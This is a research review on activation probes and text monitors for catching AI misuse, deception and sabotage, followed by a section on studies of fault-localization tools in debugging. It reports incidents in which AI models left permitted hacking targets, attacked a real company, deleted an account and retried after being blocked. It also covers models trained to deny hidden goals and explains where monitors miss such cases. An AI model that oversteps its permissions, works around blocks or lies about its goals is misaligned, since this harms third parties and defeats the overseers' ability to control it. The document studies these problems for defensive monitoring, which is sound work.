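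Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless 500 tokens and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would label those tokens harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing their score towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by *e*^*z*, where *z* is the token's logit, so a token with a logit of −3 counts about 3,000 times less than one with a logit of 5. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. They also average the logits over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token can't dominate.

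When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final decision combines both logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have ended in a refusal, so the probe can escalate readily without causing many refusals.

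| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the last system with the second. Much of that reduction came from using two stages and from newer, better optimized text classifiers. The final step, replacing the small text classifier with a probe, cut compute about eightfold. Refusals rose slightly in that step, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

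There is weaker evidence that the probe also made the system harder to break. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the last system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage text system. If the two systems were equally hard to break, testers would still have about an even chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts.

A separate comparison, on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, measured uplift more directly. The probe combined with the Haiku classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two text classifiers combined. The probe's ranking of the exchanges also agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. This is what one would expect if activations contain information that the text monitors miss. However, the researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they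 used for the test, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is.

OpenAI uses a longer chain to monitor its own agents internally. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Finding the harmful step in an agent's run

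A coding agent's conversation may contain one harmful step among hundreds of harmless ones, so an alarm is most useful if it identifies that step. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe to do this at Reflection AI, which develops the Beam models. They divided more than 50,000 training conversations into about a million labeled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation.

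This probe keeps a running memory of 128 numbers instead of pooling scores over the whole text. It compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses these to update the memory. The score depends on that memory, so it reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. Once the model refuses a harmful request, the score can fall again and the refusal can go through.

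On test conversations, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a recent Moonshot model used as a text monitor, flagged 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. When the task was only to flag conversations that contained harm somewhere, the two were close, with the probe catching 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. Under a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the probe caught 80.2% and Kimi K3 64.9%.

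Some of the probe's advantage probably comes from its training on a million examples labeled under the study's own policy, whereas Kimi K3 had only written instructions. Alfano and colleagues didn't test a text monitor trained on the same labels, so it is hard to say how much the activations themselves added.

When a monitor is meant to stop harmful output, timing matters as much as recall. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795. The other 168 had no alarm. An early alarm may have been a correct prediction or a false positive that happened to occur in a harmful conversation.

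The probe did better on direct attempts to extract harmful help. When Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe flagged 1,171 before the model began its answer and another 24 during it. The attacker had worked against Beam without the probe, so these figures don't measure how well the probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

### Scoring many users at once

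The probe in this study scores a token during the same forward pass through the model's layers that produces the next token. The activation it needs is available partway through the pass. In principle, the score can be ready at about the same time as the next token, and the serving software can hold that token back until the score is ready.

The software that runs large models processes many users' requests together. At each step it stacks their tokens into one table, with a row for each token. Rows 1 to 512 might hold part of one user's long prompt, row 513 the latest token of a second user's answer, and row 514 the latest token of a third's. At the next step, the first user's prompt may be finished and every row may belong to a different user. A probe with a running memory would then mix up different users' conversations.

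Undercurrent, Khatri's software, rebuilds the map at every step. It takes the scheduler's list of requests, counts how many rows each one has in the current step, and adds the number of tokens already processed to get each row's position in its conversation. If it finds an unknown request, it stops with an error.

Monitoring code can also easily read the wrong activations. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the layers of some models output an activation in two parts that are added together later. Code that captures only the first part gets something quite different from the activations the probe was trained on. The probe would still return a normal-looking score between 0 and 1. Khatri's comparison of activations from two serving programs is meant to catch this error.

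### What happens when a score is late

An inline probe, the kind that can stop the model before its next token, delays each token by roughly

delay = *m*(*t*(copy) + *t*(probe)),

where *m* is the number of activations it checks per token, *t*(copy) is the time to copy one out of the model and *t*(probe) the time to score it. An asynchronous probe works through a queue instead, so the model may have moved on by the time it raises an alarm.

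If the asynchronous probe falls behind and its queue fills up, the operator can discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Undercurrent discards the oldest by default. That seems the better choice for an agent with access to a live database, because the newest tokens contain the command about to run.

The operator can set a time limit for an inline probe, such as 250 milliseconds. If the probe exceeds the limit, the system can either let the request through, which is called failing open, or stop it, which is called failing closed. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a cut-off answer. A hotel would probably prefer an interrupted cleanup job to an unchecked delete command.

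A probe that keeps timing out would use the full time limit at every token. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and removes the limit, so the model waits however long the probe takes. Operators who rely on a bounded delay need to know about this change.

Two further details limit how quickly an inline probe can act in vLLM. All users share each step, so waiting for one user's probe delays everyone. vLLM also plans a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so it generates at least one more token after the alarm. One extra token of a delete command does no damage as long as the agent's software waits for the probe before running the command.

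### The bill

An activation probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Alfano and colleagues' more elaborate probe needs about 690,000. Beam itself uses about 23 billion parameters for each token and needs roughly 46 billion operations.

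Users wait longer than you would expect from those numbers. Alfano and colleagues measured the delay with Beam running on four high-end GPUs and 64 people using it at once. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median time for a complete response rose from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds. Most of this slowdown must come from moving activations around, scheduling the probe's work and holding tokens back until their scores arrive, rather than from the probe's arithmetic.

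Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But a complete response still took 3.50 seconds, 11% longer than without the probe. Output per GPU also fell by about 20%, because five GPUs now produced roughly what four had produced without the probe. An operator short of GPUs would do better to run the probe on the same ones as the model.

Khatri measured probes on a much smaller scale, using GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a laptop without a GPU. A small neural-network probe took about 160 microseconds per activation, and eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or 2.7% of the time the model needed. The effect on overall speed was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs. The percentage would probably be larger on a GPU, where the model produces tokens much faster, but Khatri hasn't measured it.

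Developing the probe also takes compute and labeled data. Alfano and colleagues had to pass about 2.1 billion tokens of labeled conversations through Beam to collect training activations, and they compared 648 configurations of their probe and competing methods. Detection was still improving at a million labeled chunks. The finished probe works only with that version of Beam and that definition of cyber misuse. If an operator also wants to monitor for unauthorized deletions, they can add a paragraph to a text monitor's instructions, but a probe needs new labeled examples and another round of training.

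## Do live probes raise alarms about the failures that matter?

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

A second monitor can check what the probe flags. If it removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the correct ones, 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%. Because the second monitor reads only about 10,000 requests a day instead of 10 million, it can be a large language model, and perhaps a person can review the remaining 181 alarms. But the operator misses 19 harmful requests instead of 10.

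Precision would be lower if harmful requests were rarer, and the operator doesn't know how rare they are. Removing 99% of the false alarms is also harder than it sounds, because the second monitor receives only the harmless requests that the probe has already misclassified as harmful.

The example also holds only if the probe detects the right thing. Anthropic tested this by running its monitors on the transcripts of three of the 2026 break-ins.

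### Replaying the monitors on real incidents

Anthropic's cyber classifiers block users who try to hack with Claude. Anthropic tested the versions for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the instructions describe an offensive hacking exercise. Anthropic also collected probe scores on the actions alone, to see whether the models' behavior would have triggered the classifiers too. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

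The classifiers would therefore have stopped all three attacks in ordinary use, where Anthropic doesn't allow this kind of hacking. But they would also have stopped the exercises before anything went wrong, since they flagged many turns before the models reached the internet. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 of its roughly 2,070 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. Even if a classifier flagged every action after that, about two-thirds of its flags must have come from the permitted part of the run. The probes detected offensive hacking, which the exercise required, but not the model's move to a target it had no permission to attack.

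Anthropic leaves these classifiers off in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much there to be useful. To show that a probe can separate permitted from unpermitted attacks, Anthropic would need to compare the probe's scores before and after a model left the exercise, or compare them with scores from ordinary runs of the same exercise, but it reports neither comparison.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
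|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifier probes, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode (live text monitor) | 66% of actions | 7% of actions | 55% of actions |
| Offline text monitor | About 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, no rate given | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Offline text monitor without the chain of thought | About 50% of actions | No flags | Not reported |

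Auto mode had nearly the opposite problem. It is instructed not to block the intended activity in hacking exercises, and the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. This may be why auto mode would have blocked so little of it.

An agent can try again after it is blocked, so the block rate doesn't measure the chance of preventing harm. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with simple changes, and auto mode blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real company and went back to looking around. Auto mode asks the user whether to continue after three blocks in a row, so Anthropic thinks it unlikely that either model could have finished its attack without the user knowing.

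The offline monitor, a language model that reads the whole transcript, missed the worst of the three incidents because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated. With the chain of thought hidden, the monitor caught that incident, but it would have missed the internal model's attack, which it flagged only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. An operator could run the monitor both ways and investigate whatever either version flags. That would have caught all three incidents, though Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless runs each version would flag.

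Misleading reasoning might cause a probe for harm to give the wrong result, even though the probe uses the model's activations rather than the text of its argument. The activations at each token depend on all the earlier text, including that argument. The replay doesn't show whether this happens, because its probes were for hacking rather than harm.

The monitor that best fits these failures is the one Anthropic built afterwards to detect attempts to leave a test environment. Anthropic says it reliably catches the incidents in replay but gives no rates, and its designers already knew what had happened. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so a more accurate probe would have made no difference to runs that nobody was monitoring.

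### Why a high score may not make a useful alarm

Researchers often summarize a probe with its AUROC, the same kind of ranking score used in the CHIVE tests. Here it is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. But an operator has to pick one threshold, usually one that few harmless cases cross. Suppose a probe scores 5% of harmless requests above every harmful request and the other 95% below every harmful request. Its AUROC is 0.95, but it catches no harmful requests at any threshold with a false positive rate below 5%.

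*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict when an agent would obey instructions planted in a tool result. The test used the AgentDojo benchmark and the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, taken just after it had read the instructions. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

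Thresholds also failed to carry over to new cases. A second probe, which read only the last token, used a threshold chosen on separate cases to keep false alarms below 10%. On the test cases, it caught 20 of the 38 attacks but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the two sets of cases had been alike, a result that bad would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring. A text monitor with the same limit on false alarms caught 22 attacks and raised 15 false alarms. Adding activations to it changed none of its decisions on the 38 attacks.

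Gao counted false alarms per case, and the agent attempted each case ten times. Like each token in a long prompt, each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If each of *n* harmless attempts has an independent probability *p* of raising one, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts. In a harmless agent run as long as Mythos 5's 1,881 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action gives an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the true chance may be lower, but an operator can't work it out from the rate per action alone.

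Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. The most cautious choice is to place it at the highest score among *m* harmless cases. If the acceptable false positive rate is α, the probability that this threshold is too low is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability below 5%, the operator needs

*m* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

This comes to 29 cases for a 10% rate, 59 for 5% and 2,995 for the 0.1% in the opening example. The cases must be independent, so 3,000 steps from one long run are not enough. In another of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% rate.

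Activations did help in two simpler tests. With false alarms capped at 5%, adding them to a text monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% for recognizing high-stakes requests, and from 61% to 72% for predicting whether a model would refuse. The text monitor in the first test used only word patterns, so a language model monitor might have closed some of the gap. The AgentDojo result is also limited because it comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and its 38 harmful cases were two fewer than the minimum Gao set in advance.

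A probe can rank cases almost perfectly by learning the wrong property. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe for malicious instructions planted in what a computer-using agent sees. It separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But it gave scrambled controls an average score of 0.997, slightly above the 0.966 it gave real attacks, and its AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.489, no better than chance. The probe had apparently learned to detect that something was there, whether or not it was malicious. An operator would discover this only by testing the probe on harmless material that resembles an attack.

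### When the model is updated

A probe depends on how one model represents things, and companies keep changing their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the unchanged probes.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run, did little harm, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of those tests. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further, AUROC fell by that much in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the method. About 14% of the fine-tuned cases ended up below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

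The damage varied widely with what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of tests on probes for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. AUROC could also understate the loss. Probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. An operator who checked only AUROC after an update would probably have left those probes running.

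Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the signal to a different direction in the activations rather than erasing it. Realigning the activations, which needs no new labels, restored all 111 of the damaged probes that needed it in a targeted test. If this holds for large models, this loss of performance is more of a maintenance problem than a reason to avoid probes, though someone has to recheck every probe whenever the model gets more training. A text monitor is easier to reuse because it doesn't depend on the model's internal representation.

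### When an alarm interrupts the agent

Even a correct alarm can make things worse if the agent handles the interruption badly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether its task would fail. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's context.

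On questions that require combining several facts, these interruptions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to at most 38.5%. On a set of 30 harder assistant tasks, its success rate fell from 47% to at most 17%. Success rates fell much less with two other models, and with one they did not fall at all on the first benchmark. The interruptions helped only on simulated household chores, which the agents nearly always failed anyway, and the largest gain there was from 5.8% to 8.6%.

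Let *p* be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful tasks that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

In a trial of 50 household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time without interruptions (*p*). Interrupting it rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (*r*) and ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded (*d*), so its success rate rose by about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only 40% of its tasks, the same interruptions would have lowered its success rate by about 29 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a trial of this size before deploying a system that interrupts agents.

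The predictor read text rather than activations, and it looked for failed tasks, whether or not they were harmful. The booking firm would gladly leave a cleanup job unfinished to keep its 40,000 customer records, but the formula doesn't count that kind of benefit, which is the main one a safety monitor offers. The formula does account for the possibility that interrupting a harmless run might cause the agent to fail a task it would have completed, which false positive rates don't measure. Stopping the run to ask a person means the agent doesn't have to recover by itself, but it takes up the person's time.

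### Deception probes and lies outside the training data

A probe for hacking can't detect whether an agent has permission. A probe for deception might do better if agents that knowingly break rules also lie about it, and it could cover kinds of misbehavior nobody had listed in advance. But deception probes are hard to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and a model trained to say false things may have come to believe them or may just be repeating them.

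In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get around this at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it, and kept only answers in which the chain of thought showed the belief. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine verb endings when it translated her sentences into French, but when she asked, it claimed to have no information about her gender.

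When a prompt simply told a model to lie, an existing probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85, and a new one, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", had 0.81. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.) On models trained to lie, the probes' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A text monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this comparison favors it because Cooney and colleagues had selected answers whose chain of thought revealed the model's belief.

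Part of the problem was again the threshold. On the models trained to lie, the existing probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it scored a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, but the threshold chosen on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the threshold code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released with that probe in 2025. The original result was at least 96% recall at a 1% false positive rate, but recall was 73.2% with the code corrected.

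Lie detectors often struggle with unfamiliar kinds of lies. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, collected several kinds of lies from open models, and existing detectors systematically failed on some of them, especially lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used its data in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to measure how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They gave detectors the model's reply, then its word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output. Adding the first of these layers made an important difference. But for kinds of lies missing from the training data, adding more layers didn't always help, while using a larger detector did.

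### A larger probe against text monitors

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI report the strongest results so far for deception probes. They assembled about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts information the model already has from the conversation. They then used these transcripts to train probes that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

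The probes were tested on agents that had a legitimate task and, in half of the conditions, a secret instruction to also do something harmful. After each tool call, a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was inserted, and the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" were compared. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

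The gap was wider at the low false positive rates that matter to an operator. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did when used as a text monitor. The probe also cost far less to run.

The probes' lead may be smaller in practice. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's chain of thought or its system prompt, the standing instructions it starts with. The agent knew about the side task, so its activations could reflect it, while the text monitors had to infer it from the agent's actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues sensibly left out the chain of thought because future models may not reason readably, but many text monitors in use today read it. They also set each threshold on the same data they used to measure recall, and Gao's AgentDojo test shows how far a threshold can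 drift on new cases.

A 1% rate per step is also high for long runs. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run of 69 steps would have an even chance of triggering one. The general question produced false positives on BashArena's long runs, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" instead. An operator would think to ask that only if they feared that particular failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use. A model or attacker trying to evade a probe could also push the probe's recall well below the levels in any of these tests.

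### Lies that the text cannot reveal

Gao points out that a given model's activations depend only on the text, so an ideal monitor with all of that text and unlimited computing power could never do worse than a probe. Real text monitors fall well short of this, and they usually have no information about what the model learned in training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used that gap to build a test that a text monitor can't pass. Two models use the same words to deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them has it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials at a 2% false positive rate.

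The model had learned to behave normally with free-tier customers. When these customers asked about the goal, it gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of the answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that role. This is a serious problem for an auditor who questions a model before release and never poses as an enterprise customer. It is less of a problem for a live monitor, which scores the model while it talks to the customers it deceives.

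The probes also did well on seven models from the same family as Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, with AUROCs above 90% on most of them. But a simpler method worked about as well across all eight models with hidden goals. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had told the truth. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, and the best type of probe reached 90.8%. At least in this test, an operator who can see those probabilities could get the same benefit without reading activations.

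Deception probes would also miss failures that don't involve deception. Those in *Telling FIBS* look for statements that a model believes to be false. In the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading, and no attempt by any of the models to conceal what they had done. Opus 4.7 may have believed that it had permission, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not have raised an alarm when the model deleted a stranger's account.

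## When has fault localization helped people repair software faster?

An alarm can block one harmful command, but the failure will recur until somebody repairs its cause. Studies of interpretability tools have mostly measured whether investigators name the right cause or whether a probe flags the right text. They rarely measure how long the repair takes or how good it is. Software researchers have measured both, because programmers have had tools for decades that point to likely faults.

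These tools perform fault localization, which means ranking places in a program, or steps in an agent's run, by how likely they are to contain the fault. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, divide debugging into finding the faulty code, understanding why it causes the failure, and correcting it. If these take *L*, *U* and *C* minutes, a tool that finds the code instantly saves at most this share of the total:

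*L* / (*L* + *U* + *C*).

Interpretability tools often produce pointers too, such as an active SAE feature or a token with a high probe score. Somebody still has to understand what caused them and correct it.

### How a tool ranks suspicious lines

Spectrum-based fault localization compares the lines that a program runs when its tests fail with the lines it runs when they pass. A line that runs mostly in failing tests is suspicious. One common formula is the Ochiai score:

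score = failing tests that run the line / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line).

Suppose the booking firm's software has ten tests and two of them fail, both for stays that cross New Year.

| What the line does | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the nights when a stay crosses New Year | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Applies a discount code | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
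| Reads the arrival date | 2 | 8 | 0.45 |

The first line scores 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. Every test, including both that fail, runs the line that reads the arrival date, so that line scores only 2 / √(2 × 10) = 0.45. The code that handles discounts ranks second because one of the failing tests happened to use a discount. A programmer who starts there will waste some time.

The score measures association, so it can't separate a faulty line from a harmless one that always runs with it. It also can't rank a missing line. If the fault is a missing check, the tool can at best point to the code around the gap.

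### Tetris and a broken file reader

Parnin and Orso tested a tool of this kind, based on an older formula called Tarantula, with 34 graduate students. In the main experiment, 24 of them had 30 minutes to repair a version of Tetris (about 2,400 lines) in which square blocks rose when the player rotated them. They had another 30 minutes to repair NanoXML (about 4,400 lines), a library for reading data files, which wrongly reported that two matching tags didn't match. One group used the ranked list for Tetris and ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other group did the reverse.

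| Task | Average time with the list | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all who finished | 12 min 42 s | 14 min 14 s |
| Tetris, the ten strongest participants | 8 min 51 s | 14 min 28 s |
| NanoXML | 20 min 16 s | 22 min 30 s |

The difference was statistically significant only among the ten strongest participants. Parnin and Orso chose these ten afterwards because they had finished both tasks, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would give. However, a pilot with other students had also found a gain on Tetris. The list made no clear difference on NanoXML, the harder task.

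The other ten students used the list for both programs. For half of them, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris line down from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line up from 83rd to 16th. The average time on Tetris was 12 minutes 36 seconds with the worse ranking and 10 minutes 12 seconds with the original. The better ranking didn't help on NanoXML, where the average was 18 minutes 30 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 12 seconds for the original. Neither difference was significant, though groups this small could only have shown a significant difference if the effect were very large.

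Four students compensated for the worse Tetris ranking by using a different line, ranked third, in the same function as the fault. So a tool can be useful without identifying the exact faulty line. Many participants said the tool's main benefit was pointing them in the right direction.

The logs also show that finding the faulty line wasn't enough. Of ten participants who clicked on it, only one then stopped using the tool. The others kept using it for ten more minutes on average, or 61% of their time. A tool that took them to the line immediately would have saved at most about 39% of their time, and less if their earlier reading had helped them understand the program.

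*Human Attention During Localization* (2025) tracked programmers' eyes while they looked for bugs in C programs and found much the same thing. Even unsuccessful participants looked at the faulty line, but they didn't recognize the fault. Successful participants went back to the line or spent longer on it.

The list may have improved the repairs themselves. The Tetris failure came from a wrong setting for the number of orientations a square can have. Quite a few students without the list left that setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the square stopped rising. Nobody who used the list did this. A developer who blocks one delete command without asking why the agent issued it makes a similar repair, although that may be the right first step during an incident.

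### Professionals with larger programs

In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* (2016), Xia, Bao and colleagues thought that two small programs and a group of students were too little evidence to judge the whole field. They recruited 36 professional programmers from two Chinese outsourcing companies and gave them 16 real bugs from four open-source projects totaling 257,000 lines of code. Each programmer had about three hours to fix four bugs.

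A third of the programmers had no list, a third had a ten-line list with the fault in the first five places, and a third had a ten-line list with the fault in places six to ten. The programmers didn't know how good their lists were.

| Position of the fault in the list | Bugs fixed | Average time per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 47 of 48 | 11.4 minutes |
| 6th to 10th | 45 of 48 | 16.4 minutes |
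| No list | 37 of 48 | 26.5 minutes |

All three time differences were statistically significant. The averages exclude bugs that programmers failed to fix, and most of those failures were in the group without a list, so the averages probably understate the benefit.

In one bug, the program divided a whole number by 2 and lost the remainder, because Java rounds such results down. None of the three programmers without a list fixed it. One of them guessed that a calculation was losing precision, but the failing test ran too many calculations to check each one. Three others, who had a list with the fault near the top, fixed it in 7 to 16 minutes. One of these paused the program at the suspicious line, saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction, and changed the formula.

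The list reduced the number of guesses the programmers had to check, though it didn't explain the bug. Nearly all of them formed their own theories about the cause, and some compared their suspects with the tool's.

The programmers also lost patience quickly. About three-quarters checked the first five lines on the list in order, but only a third went on to the sixth. One programmer whose list had the fault further down got annoyed, gave up on the tool and went through every line the test had run.

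The main weakness of this study is that it simulated its tools. Xia and colleagues knew where each fault was and put it in the list at the chosen position. Their results show how much a reliably good tool would help, but real tools may be much less reliable. For example, the tool that Parnin and Orso used ranked the NanoXML fault 83rd.

### Why the studies disagree

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, ran a much larger experiment, with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The ranked list they tested tended not to make debugging more efficient, and they suggest it may even slightly weaken programmers' ability to detect faults.

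The researchers tracked where participants focused. Those who at first looked only briefly at the code tended to debug inefficiently, and participants usually just skimmed the lines the tool had flagged. A list of suspect lines may encourage people to skip the reading they need to recognize a fault.

Xie and colleagues' programs were probably too small for a list to save much time. *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2024) reports that they planted faults in standard algorithms, such as sorting routines, with at most 500 lines each. Someone can read a program of that length from start to finish. *L* in the formula above is therefore small, and the time spent on the list can easily exceed the time it saves. Xia and colleagues' programmers, by contrast, were searching projects they had never seen before, with tens of thousands of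 lines.

The fault's rank in the list probably explains part of the disagreement with Parnin and Orso. Moving a fault from 83rd place to 16th won't help people who give up after five or ten lines, whereas Xia and colleagues moved faults within the range that people read. But rank can't explain all of it, because Xie and colleagues' participants were slower even when the fault was near the top, though they were then more likely to find it.

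Participants also had different amounts of other evidence about the bugs. NanoXML crashed with a stack trace, a record of which functions were running at the time, so students without the list already knew where to start. They had no such clue for Tetris. The programmers in Xia and colleagues' study had only the tests and no description of the bug, so they could learn more from a list.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which one matters most. For example, none of the experiments varied only the size of the program.

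De Souza and colleagues' own results fall in between. They gave 26 participants one debugging task with a ranked list and one without. Twelve found the bug with the list and five without it, although the faults weren't among the first few entries. Participants took 22% less time on average with the list, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. De Souza and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which all 20 programmers using a tool called GZoltar found a fault in a 17,400-line program, compared with 7 of the 20 without it. GZoltar displays its scores on a map of the program's structure, which may help people see how a suspicious line fits in.

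### Asking why something happened

A ranked list doesn't show why a line is on it. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) tested a tool that traces a visible failure back to its cause. The Whyline records a program while it runs. The programmer then clicks on something on the screen and chooses a question about it.

Ko and Myers describe a drawing program that produces lines in the wrong color. The programmer clicks on a line and asks why it has that color. The Whyline shows the sequence of operations that set the color, and the programmer can ask where each value came from. After two questions, the programmer reaches an instruction that uses the green slider to set the amount of blue.

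In the experiment, 20 master's students in software engineering investigated two real bug reports for ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Half had the Whyline, and the rest had a debugger that could pause the program and step through it. Participants had to find the cause and recommend a change within 30 minutes.

The first task was to remove a checkbox from a settings window. All ten Whyline users succeeded, about twice as fast as the three people who succeeded without the Whyline. The Whyline users could start from the checkbox itself, while the other group mostly searched the code for words related to it. Those searches rarely worked because the program kept its labels in a separate compressed file.

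In the second task, a menu showed only one of two items with the same name. Four of the ten Whyline users found the cause, and nobody in the other group did. Most participants in both groups ran out of time, so the results don't show whether Whyline made people faster. Even the Whyline users who found the right code needed a long time to understand the fault. Ko and Myers conclude that Whyline helps people find the faulty function but doesn't explain what is wrong with it, because the tool has no information about what the program is supposed to do.

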